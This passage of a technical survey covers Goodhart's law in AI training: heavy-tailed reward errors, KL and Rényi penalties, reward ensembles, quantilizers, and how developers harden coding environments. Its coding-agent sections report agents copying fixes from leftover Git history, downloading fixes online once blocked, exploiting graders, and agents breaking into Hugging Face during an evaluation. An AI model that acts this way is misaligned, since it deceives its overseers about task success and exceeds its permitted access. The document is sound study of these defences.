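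El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove similar results for goals that vary continuously. When both the goal and the error follow bell curves, the correlation between score and goal among the top options shrinks extremely slowly. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average goal plateaus, which they call weak Goodhart. When the error follows a power law, the average goal rises and then falls back to where it started. During the fall, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top options, which they call strong Goodhart.

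The outcome also depends on how heavy the tail of the true values is. If true values have a heavier power-law tail than the errors, an extreme score most likely reflects an extreme true value, and the correlation between score and true value among the top options approaches 1. The search for a rare start-up that grows a thousandfold might be an example.

These results assume that an option's error does not depend on its true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this assumption fails: the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but have heavier tails for worse options. In this case, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

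Their simulation of a recommendation system shows how large the loss can be even when the score looks reliable. They sampled 100,000 settings for a system that learns what a user wants from the user's reactions. The score underestimated how much past recommendations would change the user's tastes, but its correlation with true performance was still 0.8. The setting with the highest score, 61,099, had a true performance of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting available. The user model was deliberately simple, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate how often it occurs.

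### Why a KL limit can fail

A KL limit restricts how far training can move a model, whatever the reward model's errors look like. If rewards are normally distributed, the limit also restricts how far the average reward can rise. A rise of 10 standard deviations takes at least 50 nats of KL divergence.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that limiting the KL divergence does not limit the average reward if the rewards have a heavy tail, which they define as one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For any such distribution, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

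Suppose the original model gets a reward above x with probability 1/x², and a new model exceeds some high threshold T with probability 10/T but otherwise answers as before. The answers above the threshold add about 10 or more to the average reward, since each gets at least T. With T = 1,000, they make up 1% of the new model's answers, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.08 nats. With T = 1,000,000, they make up one in 100,000 answers, and the KL divergence falls to 0.00015 nats. Because the other answers are the same as before, the model's true usefulness hardly changes, and the higher reward comes almost entirely from errors in the learned reward.

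The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which might still improve true quality. They worry more about training with a fixed KL limit, because once the average reward is large, a model can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its other answers good. They also prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if errors and true quality are independent, both have light tails, and true quality has no upper limit.

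Whether this matters in practice depends on the tails of the reward distributions that real models produce. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and 16,000 texts written by another language model. Most of the reward distributions looked close to a bell curve, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A language model that gave the best string 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model.

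These reward models therefore seem to have light tails, at least outside the regions that the search missed. Yet the gold reward fell in the 2022 experiments. Gao and colleagues point out that it would have kept rising if the errors had followed a bell curve and been independent of the gold reward. Dependence alone can cause a fall. In the example with three answers, every reward lies between 0 and 1, so there is no heavy tail, but the answer with the largest error is also the worst one. A developer can prevent the catastrophic case by capping the reward, but a cap would have changed the outcome of that example only if it was low enough to hide the difference between the good and bad answers.

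### Experiments with heavy-tailed rewards

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by giving a reward model heavy tails. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and used a stronger one as the gold reward. Before training, they raised each reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a power of 8, a reward of 2 becomes 256 and a reward of 3 becomes 6,561. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so best-of-n selection would make the same choices. But reinforcement learning works with averages, which a few extreme rewards can dominate.

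With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the model moved away from its starting point, even though the altered proxy reward generally kept rising. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order a, which is

1/(a − 1) × ln Σ pᵃ/qᵃ⁻¹

where p and q are the new and original probabilities of each answer and the sum runs over all answers. With orders from 2 to 10, the gold reward usually rose and then levelled off.

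The Rényi divergence penalizes large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily than the KL divergence does. In the example with the threshold T, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 4.6 nats both for T = 1,000 and for T = 1,000,000, so limiting it to 1 nat would rule out both policies. The KL divergence shrinks to almost nothing. A KL penalty with λ = 1 also multiplies an answer's probability by another 8,100 if its reward is 9 points higher. A Rényi penalty of order 2 makes the increase proportional to how far the reward exceeds a threshold, so an answer 10 points above the threshold gets only ten times the weight of an answer 1 point above it.

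Rényi penalties also have limits. Zhang and colleagues prove that bounding the Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for tails such as e^(−√x), which are heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law. With a power-law tail, where the chance of a reward above x is 1/x^1.5, the Rényi divergence of order 2 in the same example falls from 1.4 nats to 0.1 as T rises from 1,000 to a million, so a designer would need a higher order. The experiments also used the same penalty weight for every order, and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence for orders above 1, so part of the improvement may come from a stricter penalty. The heavy tails were artificial, although Rényi penalties also helped in a second test, where the language model earned high rewards by writing nonsense.

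### Margins from several reward models

A developer who cannot tell where a reward model is wrong can train several and see where their rewards differ. Training then uses the lowest of the rewards, or their average minus a multiple of their spread. Either choice creates the same kind of margin as the groups of cost critics described earlier.

In the example with three answers, suppose three reward models all give the good answer a reward of 0.62, but give the bad one 0.64, 0.66 and 0.30. Training on the lowest of the three rewards for each answer would favor the good answer, because one model did not learn to reward the irrelevant feature. If all three had learned to reward that feature from the same human choices and gave the bad answer 0.64, their rewards would be identical and the margin would be zero.

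Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of such ensembles. Coste and colleagues (2024) found that they help reduce overoptimization, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that they reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. One reason to expect only a partial remedy is that an ensemble's members can share the same errors, as the paired cost critics can.

A simple calculation shows how much sharing errors costs. Suppose each of m reward models has errors with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of

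σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

If a search picks the best of a million equally good options, a single reward model overrates the winner by 4.9σ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's error. If the errors of different models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces this to 3.8σ, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 3.5σ. Adding more models barely helps after that, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share. Models with different training data or different human raters should share less error than copies that differ only in their random starting points.

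### How general is the harm?

Reward models can also leave out things people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved that optimizing an incomplete measure does harm under a condition they considered plausible. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the mathematics but argues that the condition is both too weak and too strong.

In their model, the state of the world consists of several features, such as happiness and beauty. True utility depends on all of them, and the proxy depends on only some. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and increasing any feature uses limited resources. Their first theorem shows that a search that maximizes the proxy ends with every omitted feature at its lowest value. If an omitted feature were any higher, the optimizer could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes.

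Neth illustrates this with two nonnegative features, x and y. The resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, true utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Suppose the search starts at x = 3 and y = 3, with a true utility of 6. It can first raise x to 3.58 using spare resources, which lifts true utility to 6.58. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y. True utility falls back to 6 when x reaches 4 and y drops to 2, and then to 4.25 when y reaches zero.

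Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which this harm can become arbitrarily large. For any level of utility, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the lower limits on the features. Roughly, this means that gains in one feature can't make up for unlimited losses in another. They prove that the condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy, optimizing it can push true utility below any chosen level, provided some omitted feature can fall far enough.

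Neth argues that this proviso makes the condition too weak to guarantee harm in a particular case. If the search in the example starts at x = 2 and y = 2, the condition holds, but true utility rises from 4 to 4.25 because y cannot fall below zero.

The condition is also too strong because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below. Suppose true utility is 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which always lies between 0 and 1. It ranks states in the same order as x + y, and optimizing x leads to the same corner, so the search still does harm from the same starting point even though the condition fails.

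Neth proposes two replacements. The first, Minimal Balance, requires that every state with the highest true utility keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then cannot produce the best outcome, although it may still improve on the present. The second, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Fully optimizing the proxy is then guaranteed to make things worse. In the example, Actual Balance holds at x = 3 and y = 3, where the present utility of 6 is higher than the 4.25 available without y, but it fails at x = 2 and y = 2.

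Actual Balance matches the harm more closely, but it assumes that nothing the optimizer could gain would make up for losing the omitted feature, which is much of what a critic would dispute. The rest of the argument depends on the first theorem, which requires every omitted feature to use resources that the proxy could use instead. Optimizing the proxy doesn't favor removing a feature that uses no such resources. The theorem also describes the end of the search, and Neth notes that it doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

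*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) is more pessimistic about general-purpose AI. It argues that developers cannot find the point where optimization turns harmful in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal or measure the tail of the errors. It considers strong Goodhart a plausible default and proposes stopping optimization early to leave a safety margin. The measurements by Kwa and colleagues give some evidence against heavy tails as the default, though only for two small reward models. The claim that developers cannot locate the harmful point in advance is harder to rebut, because the 2022 curves that predicted the peak relied on a gold reward that real developers don't have.

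Neth suggests optimizing a proxy until true utility starts to fall, then stopping and building a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse, which developers may have even when they cannot measure how much. In the example that starts at x = 3 and y = 3, this method would stop the search near 6.58, just below the best possible value of 6.64. The method works less well if the harm appears long after the optimization that caused it, or if an AI system resists being switched off.

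## Coding agents and repaired training environments

Developers check a coding agent's work by running its code against a limited set of tests. This can avoid the errors of a learned reward model, but the tests are still only a stand-in for a correct solution. An agent can exploit them to earn a high reward without doing the intended task, which is an example of reward hacking. Developers respond by repairing the tests and the environments agents work in, which they call hardening.

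### How an agent can pass the tests without solving the task

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Developers train it in environments, each of which typically contains a real software project as it stood before someone fixed a bug, a description of the bug, and hidden tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its version passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't.

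Most software projects store their past versions in Git. If developers rewind a project to the version before a bug was fixed but leave the later versions in storage, an agent can find the official fix there and copy it. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models did this. Stricter tests would not help, because the official fix is correct. The training is supposed to teach the agent to repair software, but it teaches the agent to look for answers instead.

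In one early run, agents used reference code left in the environment in 12% of all attempts at one type of task and in 43% of rewarded attempts. Attempts that used that code were therefore about five times as likely to earn a reward as those that did not.

Training then amplifies the difference. Zhang and colleagues had the agent attempt each task eight times, and the method compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other seven. If one attempt succeeds by copying the fix and the other seven fail without copying, the successful attempt's reward is 1 above the average of the others, and each failed attempt's reward is 1/7 below. Training makes every step of the copying attempt more likely, including the search for leftover files. On the hardest tasks, copying may be the only behavior that earns a reward. The researchers removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files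 against tampering.

### Four repairs in the Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how much simple repairs help. Its four families of tasks are processing data, tracing faults through logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing datasets. Each family has six steps, all of which an agent can complete honestly. Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek in an isolated sandbox with no network access.

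A grader outside the sandbox recalculated the correct results, and a set of fixed rules searched the log of each run for exploits. A run could therefore be marked both correct and exploitative. Thaman checked 100 runs by hand and found that the rules had wrongly flagged 3 of 50 and missed no exploits in the other 50.

Exploit rates ranged from zero for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, whereas V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but it does not isolate the cause, because the two models' later training differed in other ways.

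The original environments stored grading scripts and related files where the agent could read them, as is common practice. Thaman added four protections, first separately and then together.

| Protection | Exploit rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | |
| Protected grading files and strict rules for accepting output | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| Access only to the files the task needs | 4.1% | 36.9% |
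| Verification of each step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| File names or markers that change with each task | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

The protections did not hinder honest work. Agents completed 83.2% of tasks without them and 82.8% with all four, a difference that could easily be chance. If each protection removed its usual share of the exploits that the others left, the combined exploit rate would be 1.3%. The measured rate was slightly lower, at 0.8%, which suggests that each protection catches exploits the others miss. The 6.5% baseline exploit rate is higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 models' individual rates, so the two sets of figures probably cover different mixes of runs.

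Thaman also made the tasks harder without adding any shortcuts. Successful honest runs typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. It went from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. A model may therefore have a low exploit rate on easy tasks only because honest work was easier than exploiting a shortcut. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Thaman expects hardening the environments to bring diminishing returns as newer models find subtler exploits, unless the defences keep improving.

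### Repairing environments while the agent trains

During training, the agent keeps searching after each repair. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of up to nine agents in 147 environments. Every one to three days, they audited 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. By the end of the run, they had merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Many of the fixes addressed ordinary faults, such as crashes and impossible tasks, but 60 environments had been giving agents some form of the reference answer, most often in feedback messages.

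When one way to an answer was blocked, the agents often found another. The researchers removed later versions from the project histories, but in 24 of 66 sessions later audited on one set of tasks, the agents had gone online and downloaded the project or its fix from the public site that hosts it. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. The agents were using the nearest unblocked strategy, getting the same answer from the closest place still open.

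Zarov and colleagues could not switch off the network because some tasks need to download software, so they wrote rules that allow only particular sites and requests. Their general advice is to "close the property, not the symptom". For copied fixes, this means ensuring that nothing the agent can reach contains the answer, whether in the project history or elsewhere. Where an agent might store the answers to known tests, they recommend generating new tests for every submission.

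Repairs can also do harm. Some of the new checks blocked legitimate programs, and an agent that wrongly receives a zero for good work learns to avoid it. The researchers therefore tested their checks on real sessions and set many of the checks to warn without blocking.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the technology company Xiaomi started repairing its coding environments before training. Its team had a separate agent search the environments for exploits, beginning with known examples, and the agent found many that the team had never seen. The team repaired the environments and ran the agent again, which exposed more weaknesses. They repeated this process until the agent could not find a working exploit in any environment.

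Xiaomi's team kept auditing during training because the model might discover shortcuts that the search had missed. When a grader confirmed that an attempt depended on a leaked answer, it set the reward to zero so that training would not reinforce the behavior. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. With about 25,000 attempts per training step, a rate of 1% would still mean 250 confirmed hacks per step.

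Coding models can keep looking for leaked answers after the answers have been removed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 difficult coding tasks in an environment with no later project versions and no network access. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui thinks the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers, but the experiment did not follow their training, so it cannot confirm that explanation. The models could also read files but not change them, which may have led them to search more than they would in ordinary work.

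Such behavior can have consequences outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The evaluation organisation METR concluded in an August 2026 report that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

### What "no exploit found" proves

As with the noise tests on image classifiers, if a searcher fails in n independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its chance of success per attempt is below about 3/n. This limit applies only to that searcher, not to a more capable one.

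Suppose a weak model finds a certain exploit once in 1,000 attempts on average. It has a 90% chance of missing the exploit in 100 attempts, in which case the developers will probably declare the environment clean. A stronger model that finds the exploit once in 20 attempts has a 99.4% chance of finding it in 100 attempts.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to harden 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They then had stronger models attack the hardened tasks.

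The process first moves the program that checks the agent's work into a separate sandbox, which receives only the files the agent is supposed to produce. Luna then alternates between attacking the checker and repairing it. As attacker, it can read the checker's code. A repair must pass a review, every known honest solution must still work, and a fresh agent must be able to solve the task honestly. The process ends when the attacker runs out of attempts without finding an exploit, or after 15 rounds.

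The next table shows the share of tasks that Claude Opus 5, one of the stronger models, exploited at least once in three attempts. The last column gives the share it solved when it worked honestly.

| State of the tasks | Exploited without seeing the checker's code | Exploited after reading the code | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.3% | 100% | 96.1% |
| Checker moved to a separate sandbox | 47.1% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
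| After 2 rounds | 28.4% | 84.3% | 99.0% |
| After 5 rounds | 19.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| After 10 rounds | 18.6% | 74.5% | 97.1% |
| After 15 rounds | 17.6% | 71.6% | 98.0% |

Hardening by a weaker model clearly helped against a stronger one, but an attacker who could read the code could still exploit most tasks. Progress had also slowed, with the last five rounds lowering the two exploit rates by only 1.0 and 2.9 percentage points.

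Neither column directly measures what would happen in training. An agent in training usually can't read the checker, but it gets far more than three attempts and can learn from each reward what the checker accepts. Three failures are also weak evidence of safety. Across three sets of tasks, Opus 5 originally exploited 295 tasks without seeing the code. After hardening, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. An attacker with a 20% chance of success per attempt would fail three times in a row about half the time.

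Searching for new attacks after every repair left fewer tasks exploitable than repairing each task once. Zeng and colleagues tested the single repair by collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each task and then repairing it, with the same checks on the repair. After reading the code, Opus 5 could still exploit 87.3% of these tasks, compared with 71.6% under the repeated process. In one task, Luna found a new weakness in each of several successive repairs. Opus 5 later failed in all three attempts against the final version, but succeeded in all three against the version repaired once.

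A defender can partly make up for a weaker searcher by giving it more information. When Luna attacked without seeing the checker's code, attacks on the finished tasks by an Opus 5 that could see the code succeeded in 91.2% of attempts. When Luna could see the code too, Opus 5's attacks succeeded in 63.1%.

Making a checker stricter can also make it reject good work, and a checker that rejected everything would be impossible to exploit but useless. Without the review and the tests on honest solutions, the same attacks succeeded in 57.5% of attempts, which is better than 63.1%, but Opus 5's honest success rate fell from 91.2% to 71.2% of attempts.

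### Why an imperfect score stays exploitable

Repairing an environment might only require more rounds and better searchers. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked the more basic question of whether a proxy that differs from the true goal can ever be safe to optimize, whatever path the search takes.

Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of a policy π under two reward functions, such as a proxy and the true goal. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

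J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy and a true goal form a hackable pair if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ improves one score and worsens the other. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. Two kinds of proxy are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same score, and an equivalent proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does.

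Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only clean each room or leave it alone, which gives eight possible policies. Switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward gains at least 1 from the attic and bedroom and loses at most 1 from the kitchen, so the true reward never falls.

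This safety disappears if the robot can choose any probability of cleaning each room. Suppose it starts by cleaning every room half the time, for a proxy reward of 1.0 and a true reward of 1.5. If it then cleans the attic 60% of the time and the kitchen 30% of the time, the proxy reward rises to 1.1 and the true reward falls to 1.4. Much smaller changes in the same proportions also raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

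The first theorem generalizes this. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy close enough to that one. On any such set, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward. Total reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two non-trivial sets of weights rank policies differently, some small change to a policy in the open set raises one sum and lowers the other, and the changed policy is still in the set. The result also holds when only policies that score close to the best on the proxy are considered.

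A coding environment is fully repaired only if its score ranks policies exactly as the true goal does. Developers may manage this for a narrow task with a complete specification. It is much harder when the goal is to fix a bug without breaking anything else users depend on, because the tests cover only some of those things.

The theorem proves that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and suggest studying when a hackable proxy is still safe under limited optimization.

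Their second theorem is more encouraging. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it with a condition missing from the original. Each policy is described by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state. If the set of policies is finite and these descriptions do not all lie on one line, then every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is non-trivial and not equivalent to it.

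The cleaning robot example shows why a finite set of policies allows some error in the proxy. With eight policies, a designer can reduce the kitchen's weight in the proxy from 1 to 0 without reversing any comparison, although some policies that should differ tie at 0. The proxy favors a dirty kitchen only when the weight is below 0.

More generally, suppose the true values of any two policies are either equal or at least g apart. A proxy whose error is below g/2 for every policy then cannot rank a worse policy above a better one. This fixed margin holds however hard an optimizer searches. A neural network on a computer also has finitely many settings, but so many that the smallest gap between different true values may be far smaller than the error of any realistic test. The theorem also shows only that some safe proxy exists, not that a particular set of tests is safe.

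### When the agent's predictions are wrong

An agent can go wrong in a similar way even if its reward is exactly right. Some agents plan with a world model, a learned simulation that predicts the results of their actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. On any set of policies that contains an open set, every imperfect world model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or either the model's ranking or the true ranking is trivial.

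The paper gives no matching guarantee for world models on finite sets. It gives a counterexample in which the conditions that ensure a safe proxy reward do not ensure a safe world model, and leaves open whether any other conditions would. Changing a reward changes a policy's value in direct proportion, but changing a prediction also changes which states the agent expects to reach later, so its effect on the rankings is more complicated.

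The paper does prove a guarantee for a weaker goal, which is to rule out only large reversals. Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1. Let δ be the greatest distance between the predicted and true probabilities of what happens next, over all states and actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. No two policies can then be in the wrong order by more than ε in both the model and reality, as long as the agent's planning horizon is at most

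H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The horizon H is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. It is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate raises H to only 101 steps, because small errors build up over a long plan.

Within that horizon, the guarantee holds for every policy, however hard the agent searches. But δ has to cover the worst prediction in any state, including states that never appeared in the training data. A designer who estimates δ from ordinary test runs may set the horizon too long. An agent that plans with the model can then favor plans that pass through states the model predicts badly.

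## Quantilizers and other limits on the search itself

Most of the defences described so far improve the score, the rules or the safety margin, but leave the search as strong as before. A designer can instead weaken the search. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this with a mathematical guarantee. Her quantilizer picks at random from the high-scoring actions rather than always taking the highest-scoring one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal.

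### How a quantilizer chooses

The designer supplies a proxy score, a fraction q and a trusted distribution. The trusted distribution gives the probability of each action under some process whose risks are acceptable, such as a person doing the same job. The quantilizer keeps the actions with the highest proxy scores, up to a total probability of q under the trusted distribution. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by trusted probability.

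A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks a random action from the top 10% of a trusted distribution, ranked by score. With q = 1 it copies the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer limited to actions the trusted distribution includes. To approximate q = 0.01, a program could draw 1,000 actions from the trusted distribution, keep the ten with the highest scores and pick one of the ten at random.

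Taylor illustrates the danger with a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Human traders rarely try strategies that would crash the market, so a quantilizer based on their behavior would rarely try them either, even if those strategies scored highest.

### The bound on harm

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer keeps a share q of the total probability and rescales it to add up to 1. Each action it keeps becomes at most 1/q times as likely, and the others drop to zero, so

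Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm under the trusted distribution. If q is 0.01 and the trusted process causes a disaster once in a million choices, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000.

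Suppose only one of a million equally likely actions is disastrous. In the worst case, that action has the highest proxy score, so a maximizer always picks it. The quantilizer chooses at random from the top 1%, or 10,000 actions, so it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the disastrous one. If that action had scored below the top 1%, the quantilizer would never pick it.

The proof doesn't depend on which actions are harmful, so the bound holds wherever the true boundary lies. The designer only has to know how often the trusted process does harm. The quantilizer uses the proxy's scores only to rank actions, so an error of a million does no more damage than an error just large enough to put the same action at the top.

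MIRI adds that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. A strategy that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as D does would break the bound if all the harm came from that action. Every strategy with the guarantee must therefore give each action a a probability of at most D(a)/q, and it maximizes its expected score by assigning that maximum to the highest-scoring actions first.

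### What the guarantee assumes

The bound is useful only if the trusted process rarely does harm. If that process causes a disaster in 2% of choices and q is 0.01, the bound is 200%, which guarantees nothing. If its risk is one in a million and the designer will accept one in 1,000, the designer cannot set q below 0.001.

The designer also needs a trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where such distributions would come from. Recordings of people at work are an obvious source, but the quantilizer usually needs a model that imitates those people, and the model may be wrong about rare actions. If it takes the disastrous action once in 10,000 choices instead of once in a million, the bound for q = 0.01 rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Testing the model directly would take about three million samples, all harmless, to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in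 a million.

Hidden benefits can also weaken the guarantee. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits an action's true value into the proxy score and a hidden part, which covers everything the proxy leaves out. Suppose the hidden part averages at least −k under the trusted distribution and never exceeds c for any action. Its average under the quantilizer is then at least

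−(k + (1 − q)c)/q

If c is zero, this is the original bound. But suppose c is 1, k is zero and q is 0.01. The lowest-scoring 99% of actions might each have a hidden benefit of 1, and the top 1% a hidden harm of 99. The hidden part averages zero under the trusted distribution, but the quantilizer chooses only from the top 1%, so it loses 99 every time. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and Carey proves that copying the trusted distribution is the safest strategy in that case. MIRI acknowledges the related weakness that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

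### How the bound weakens over repeated choices

Suppose a program sets ten valves on a pipe, one after another. Each valve has ten settings that human operators choose equally often, and the pipe bursts only if every valve is at its highest setting. Operators who set each valve independently would burst the pipe once in ten billion attempts. If the proxy is the flow through the pipe, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 applied to each valve in turn always picks the highest setting, so it bursts the pipe every time.

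Each choice stayed within its own bound, because the highest setting became only ten times as likely. But when harm depends on a combination of choices, these factors of ten multiply. Over T independent choices, a quantilizer can make a particular combination up to (1/q)^T times as likely, which here is 10¹⁰. If each valve could only cause a separate leak, the harms would add instead, and the expected total would be at most ten times what the operators would cause.

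The program could avoid the multiplication by ranking complete combinations of ten settings and drawing from the top 10% of those. The pipe would then burst at most once in a billion attempts, but the program's proxy score would improve much less. Suppose a task has 100 independent choices whose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Applying q = 0.01 to each choice raises the average total score by about 267, while applying it once to complete sequences raises it by about 27.

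A designer can also divide a fixed allowance among the choices. Keeping the total factor at 100 over ten choices requires q = 0.63 for each choice, so the quantilizer can discard only the worst 37% of actions each time. Over 100 choices, it can discard less than 5% each time.

### Best-of-n selection has a similar bound

Best-of-n selection, which draws n options and keeps the highest-scoring one, also limits the search. It can pick an action only if the action is among the n draws, which happens with probability

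1 − (1 − D(a))ⁿ

The probability that best-of-n sampling picks an answer a is never more than n × D(a), where D(a) is the probability of drawing a in a single sample. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the same quantity to bound how far the method moves a language model from its original behavior. Picking the best of 100 answers therefore makes no answer more than 100 times as likely, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The quantilizer does slightly better within that limit. If scores follow a bell curve, its choice averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100.

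A limit on KL divergence gives weaker protection against rare disasters because it restricts an average over all answers. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed rewards, a model could go from giving extreme answers one time in a million to giving them 1% of the time with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Picking the best of 100 samples has a KL divergence of up to 3.6 nats but would give extreme answers at most 0.01% of the time. If extreme answers are disastrous, the first model is at least 100 times as dangerous despite its smaller KL divergence.

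The Rényi divergence gives more weight to large increases in probability. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the Rényi divergence of order α for best-of-n by

1/(α − 1) × ln[nᵅ/(α(n − 1) + 1)]

For n = 100, the Rényi divergence is 3.9 nats at order 2. As the order grows, it approaches ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which corresponds to any single answer becoming at most 100 times as likely.

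The bound on rare disasters doesn't stop best-of-n from picking worse answers as n grows. Suppose an answer's true value equals its proxy percentile, from 0 to 1, except that the top 0.1% of answers are worthless. The average true value of the chosen answer is then n/(n + 1) × 0.999ⁿ⁺¹. It rises from 0.50 with one answer to 0.94 with about 30, then falls to 0.89 with 100 and 0.37 with 1,000.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as n grows, the average true reward under best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction or reverses once, provided the true reward has an upper limit. A developer who sees it rise and then fall can therefore stop looking for a better n. To find the turning point, the developer still needs a sample of answers with known true rewards.

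### Tests on games and a simulated robot

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed proxy:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true reward subtracts a penalty for this trick.

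The trusted distributions came from recordings of people playing Mountain Car (901 recordings), Hopper (3,835) and Video Pinball (380). Carey ranked the recordings by proxy score and built each quantilizer by training a neural network to imitate the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%. He compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the recordings and with an agent trained to maximize the proxy.

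In all three tasks, the maximizers earned high proxy scores but low true rewards, and the quantilizers beat them. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Video Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, because the hidden part of the reward could never be positive. The poor result there may be due to a shortage of data, since the top 1% of 380 recordings is only about four games.

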